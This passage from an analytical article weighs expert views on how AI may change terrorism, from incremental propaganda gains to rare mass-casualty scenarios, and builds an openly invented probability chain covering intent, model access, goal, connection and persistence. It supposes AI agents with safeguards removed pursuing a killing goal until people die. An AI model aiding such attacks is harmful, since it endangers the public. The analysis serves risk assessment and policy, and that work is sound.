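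By the article's own account, nobody has tested either checklist against evidence, so the three tests are better for organising an argument than for making predictions. History gives the argument firmer support. Terrorists adopted newspapers, television and social media early, but for attacks they have mostly used what was cheap and easy to get. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons but has not yet shown a serious ability to use them.

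In a similar forecast for CSIS, Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian expect AI to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning, but not to "transform terrorism overnight". According to HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats*, they say that groups short of resources choose reliable and affordable methods, but can also put existing technology to new uses, as the hijackers did on 11 September 2001. That attack killed nearly 3,000 people without any advanced weapon, so groups that prefer simple tools can still carry out large attacks.

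### More effective ordinary attacks

Other specialists think that more efficient terrorism is already a serious danger. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism said in July 2025 that terrorists were using AI "to accelerate existing activities rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities" (quoted in ADF, 2026). Glazzard and his co-authors take much the same view. The main difference is that Hadley expects more harm from the acceleration, especially once people can run capable open-weight models without safeguards.

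In Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst compares pairs of past attacks to show how large the harm could be. The Boston Marathon bombing killed five people and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. The San Bernardino shooting killed 14 and the 2015 Paris attacks killed 130. Brobst attributes these gaps largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, which AI can assist with. But a married couple carried out the San Bernardino attack, whereas the Islamic State sent a trained team to Paris. A chatbot could have improved the couple's plan, but there would still have been only two attackers.

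In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026), Brian Fishman argues that raising the abilities of the least capable attackers matters as much as raising those of the most capable. Fishman used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups and now helps run a company that sells safety services to AI firms, a commercial interest he declares. He expects small groups to carry out targeted attacks with partly autonomous drones within the next few years. Armed groups often accept less precise weapons than armies do, so they could use less advanced AI. But the practical limits on AI weapons still apply, and a few years is a short time to overcome them.

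In *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Tricia Bacon, who studies terrorism at American University, called the groups' use of AI "largely an incremental shift", with improvements of perhaps 5 or 10 percent in some activities of some organisations. Antonia Juelich agreed that most gains so far were gradual, but thought they could add up until a group overcame a problem it had long been unable to solve.

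Juelich's example was ISWAP, one of the two Boko Haram factions, which had long experimented with arming drones. Former members told her that AI finally gave them the answers they needed, although they had also used the internet and had foreign help. Juelich makes a good point that a capability can be new to a group even if it already exists elsewhere, as armed drones were for this faction and chemical weapons would be for most terrorist groups.

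### Rare catastrophes

A third view gives most weight to improbable attacks that could kill enormous numbers of people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, urges states to keep AI capabilities that could serve as weapons away from rogue actors. It models this on the long effort to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

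Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Being unable to rule out such help is a much weaker finding than expecting it, although it may be enough to justify a precaution. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

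In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) examined the most extreme case, in which terrorists cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. They judged this possible in theory but extremely unlikely in the near to medium term. A direct attack would take extraordinary capability. Sabotaging humanity's defence against another catastrophe might take much less, but would matter only if that catastrophe was already on its way.

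They also considered terrorists with an artificial superintelligence, an AI better than people at every cognitive task. They wrote that how easily terrorists could get one would depend on whether it needed a huge data centre or just a laptop and an internet connection. If it needed a data centre, a radicalised employee would be a particular danger.

### Who would want it

In *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), the philosopher Émile Torres asked who would cause a global catastrophe if they had the means. Torres observed that people who study existential risks, which threaten human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects, had said surprisingly little about this. Torres's *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023) distinguishes four goals such people might have: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing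 human extinction.

A group's goal affects which methods it would accept. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened survivors. A method that left the planet uninhabitable would not have served that goal. Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber who wanted to end industrial civilisation, might have objected to relying on AI at all.

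Kallenborn and Ackerman think that at least a few of the world's 8 billion people almost certainly want to destroy humanity. Even one in 100 million would be 80 people. Kallenborn and Ackerman find it somewhat reassuring that an attack on that scale would be much harder for one person than for a group, and that the members of a group would usually all have to share the motive. A capable AI agent weakens this protection. It could not do accomplices' physical work, but it could do the computer work of several people whom the attacker would otherwise have to persuade to join.

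The best-known group with such a goal is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe the cult had to bring about the apocalypse. After failing to win seats in Japan's parliament, the cult turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device to cause earthquakes. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

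Aum had trained scientists, a great deal of money and a willingness to kill indiscriminately, yet it came nowhere near its goal. In *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons efforts*, Bleek found that its biological programme was the most extensive that anyone had uncovered outside a government, and that repeated failures did not deter the group. The case shows that people with extreme motives can organise, fund their plans and persist, but also that practical difficulties can defeat them anyway.

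Bacon's main worry about a doomsday attack is what Aum could have done with AI, and she asks the same about Kaczynski and about al-Qaeda in the 1990s. All three already had some scientific ability, which AI would have added to. But she also points out that these are three examples among hundreds of groups. A study of Aum led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig reached a similar view of the odds. CNAS (2011) quotes its comparison of such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers prove harmless but "some chambers are loaded".

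Most armed groups want something they could not enjoy in a ruined world, such as territory, followers or concessions from a government. Fishman notes that many calibrate their violence carefully, because too much can lose them support or provoke an overwhelming response. Bacon does not think al-Shabaab, the Somali jihadist group, seeks or needs a weapon of mass destruction.

Juelich thinks the usual focus on apocalyptic cults leads people to underestimate how many groups might try. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State both attempted to make chemical or biological weapons, and her interviewees said that Boko Haram's leaders had discussed biological weapons. Those weapons seemed out of reach, and the leaders disagreed more about releasing such a weapon than about acquiring one. A group can want such a weapon for leverage.

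Leverage is a poor motive for the full scenario, though. A group that threatens an attack to win concessions has to be able to call it off, so it would not want an AI agent that kept going until people were dead. Juelich's argument is a reason to worry more about mass-casualty weapons, but it is a weaker reason to expect that somebody would tell an agent to carry out a massacre and leave it running.

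Torres also discusses a different approach by the researcher Luke Kemp, who asks who would bear most responsibility for a global catastrophe. This directs attention to the powerful organisations whose activities create the danger, whatever they intend. Torres would combine the two approaches. For a misused AI model, this would mean examining the developer who released it as well as the extremist who gave the orders.

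### An example with invented numbers

An example using the five links of intent, access, goal, connection and persistence can show how this kind of risk works. All the probabilities in it are invented, so nobody should quote them as estimates.

The percentages are for one hypothetical extremist group over ten years, assuming it can get a frontier model only by stealing one. Each percentage in the middle column is the chance that a link holds if all the links above it have held.

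| Link | Invented chance | Chance that everything so far has held |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: the group decides to use AI for mass killing | 10% | 10% |
| Access: it gets a capable model | 2% | 0.2% |
| Goal: the model works towards the killing | 50% | 0.1% |
| Connection: its output reaches something that can kill | 10% | 0.01% |
| Persistence: the work continues until people die | 20% | 0.002% |

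The full scenario has a 1 in 50,000 chance, even though every link except access has at least a 10 percent chance. It is much less likely than any single link because every link has to succeed.

If the group also has a 15 percent chance of getting a model through a hosted account and a 30 percent chance through an open-weight download, it goes without one only if all three routes fail. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.70, or about 58 percent. The group's chance of access therefore rises from 2 to 42 percent, and the chance of the full scenario rises to about 1 in 2,400.

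The extra routes change which controls reduce the risk most. Perfect security for model weights would remove the risk entirely if theft were the only route, but with three routes it reduces the total by only about 3 percent. Halving the chance of connection, for example through better control of explosives, halves the total in both cases. If access were certain, the total would be 1 in 1,000, and only changes to the other four links could reduce it.

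The example somewhat undervalues securing model weights because it treats all models as equally useful. A frontier model might be able to do things that no public model can, and preventing its theft would keep attackers from using those abilities until a comparable open-weight model came out.

The total risk also grows with the number of groups, even if the risk from each is tiny. If a hundred groups like this one acted separately, each with all three routes open, the chance of at least one success would be about 4 percent. The world probably has fewer than a hundred groups with a one-in-ten chance of choosing mass killing by AI.

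Small errors in the guesses also have a large effect. Doubling every percentage in the table would make the total about 1 in 1,600, and halving every one would make it 1 in 1.6 million. Two reasonable people could easily differ by that much on each link and reach totals a thousandfold apart, so a precise figure for the real risk would deserve very little trust.

### Why the links are not independent

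How a group gets its model affects its chances at the later links. Suppose half the groups with access use a hosted account, where the provider can refuse requests or close the account. Their chances for goal, connection and persistence are 20, 10 and 5 percent, which multiply to 0.1 percent. The other half have the model's weights and have removed the safeguards, so their chances at the same three links are 90, 10 and 30 percent, which multiply to 2.7 percent. The average across all groups is 1.4 percent.

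Averaging each link first gives 55, 10 and 17.5 percent, which multiply to 0.96 percent. This misses nearly a third of the risk because the groups whose models are most likely to help are also the hardest to stop.

A group's own traits can also make several links more likely at once. Aum's extreme beliefs gave it the intent and helped it persist through failure, and its money and scientists would have helped with access and connection. A more capable model could also affect several links, by pursuing a goal better, helping people connect it to equipment and recovering from its own errors. It might strengthen intent too, because people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible.

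Other relationships between the links reduce the risk. The people most intent on indiscriminate killing are mostly the least able to steal a guarded model. A group that acquires more equipment and works for longer may be more likely to succeed, but it also gives the police more to find. A serious estimate would have to follow particular kinds of attacker through the whole sequence instead of multiplying average probabilities for all attackers.

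### Where the disagreement lies

The specialists disagree partly about how willing terrorists are to adopt AI. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) looked for reasons why terrorists had been relatively slow to adopt it. In May 2026, the CTC at West Point article cited the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer's observation that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI, which he attributed to a lack of operational need. Two months later, Juelich published her evidence that both Boko Haram factions had been using it for years.

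Her findings contradict that observation but fit the article's wider theory quite well. According to the theory, terrorists look for technology that is cheap, simple and easy to obtain, as chatbots are. An autonomous agent connected to weapons is complicated and unproven, so the theory implies that they would adopt it much more slowly. Evidence that groups readily use chatbots is therefore little help in judging whether they would attempt the full scenario.

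AI adoption also varies between groups. Bacon told Byman and colleagues that al-Shabaab seemed to lag behind Boko Haram, partly because American air strikes make it wary of phones and the internet, and partly because it was already struggling to learn how to use drones. She thinks the real test will be groups that form now and build their methods around AI from the start. Delays in adoption may not last long. Fishman and his colleagues wondered in 2007 why al-Qaeda was neglecting social media, and within three years the group was adopting it in earnest. Broekaert and Clarke say the wider debate about what drives terrorists to innovate is unsettled.

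How much weight to give rare events is partly a question of values. Suppose that terrorists kill 8,000 people a year and AI makes their ordinary attacks 5 percent deadlier, causing 400 more deaths a year. A catastrophe that killed 10 million people and had a 1 in 25,000 chance of happening each year would also cause 400 deaths a year on average. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why people who agree on all the available evidence can still have different priorities. The extra deaths from ordinary attacks would be visible every year, but nobody can measure the probability of the catastrophe.

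Glazzard and his co-authors warn that concentrating on hypothetical catastrophes takes money and attention from other counter-terrorism work. They also fear that repetition alone can make a danger seem more plausible. Their main example is the fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction, which was important to the case for invading Iraq in 2003. The warning is fair, but it applies most to drastic responses. Better control of explosives or closer checks on suspicious accounts would be worthwhile against ordinary attacks even if no catastrophe came.

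The remaining disagreement is about whether better models will remove the practical obstacles that have stopped terrorists before. The sceptics have a good record so far. President Obama warned in 2009 that terrorists wanted to launch cyberattacks, and nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation. But for most of that time, attackers had to find or train their own experts. A group could now get some of that expertise by gaining access to an agent that can break into networks by itself, so that record is a weaker guide to the future.

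Physical weapons are harder, and the available evidence does not show that AI turns beginners into competent weapon makers. Juelich's interviewees described people dying in experiments with explosives after apparently following AI instructions. It is unclear whether the instructions were wrong or were followed badly. Better models would help more with the first problem than with the second. Juelich says a biological attack would still require laboratory work, facilities and materials, and considers a chemical attack more realistic at present.
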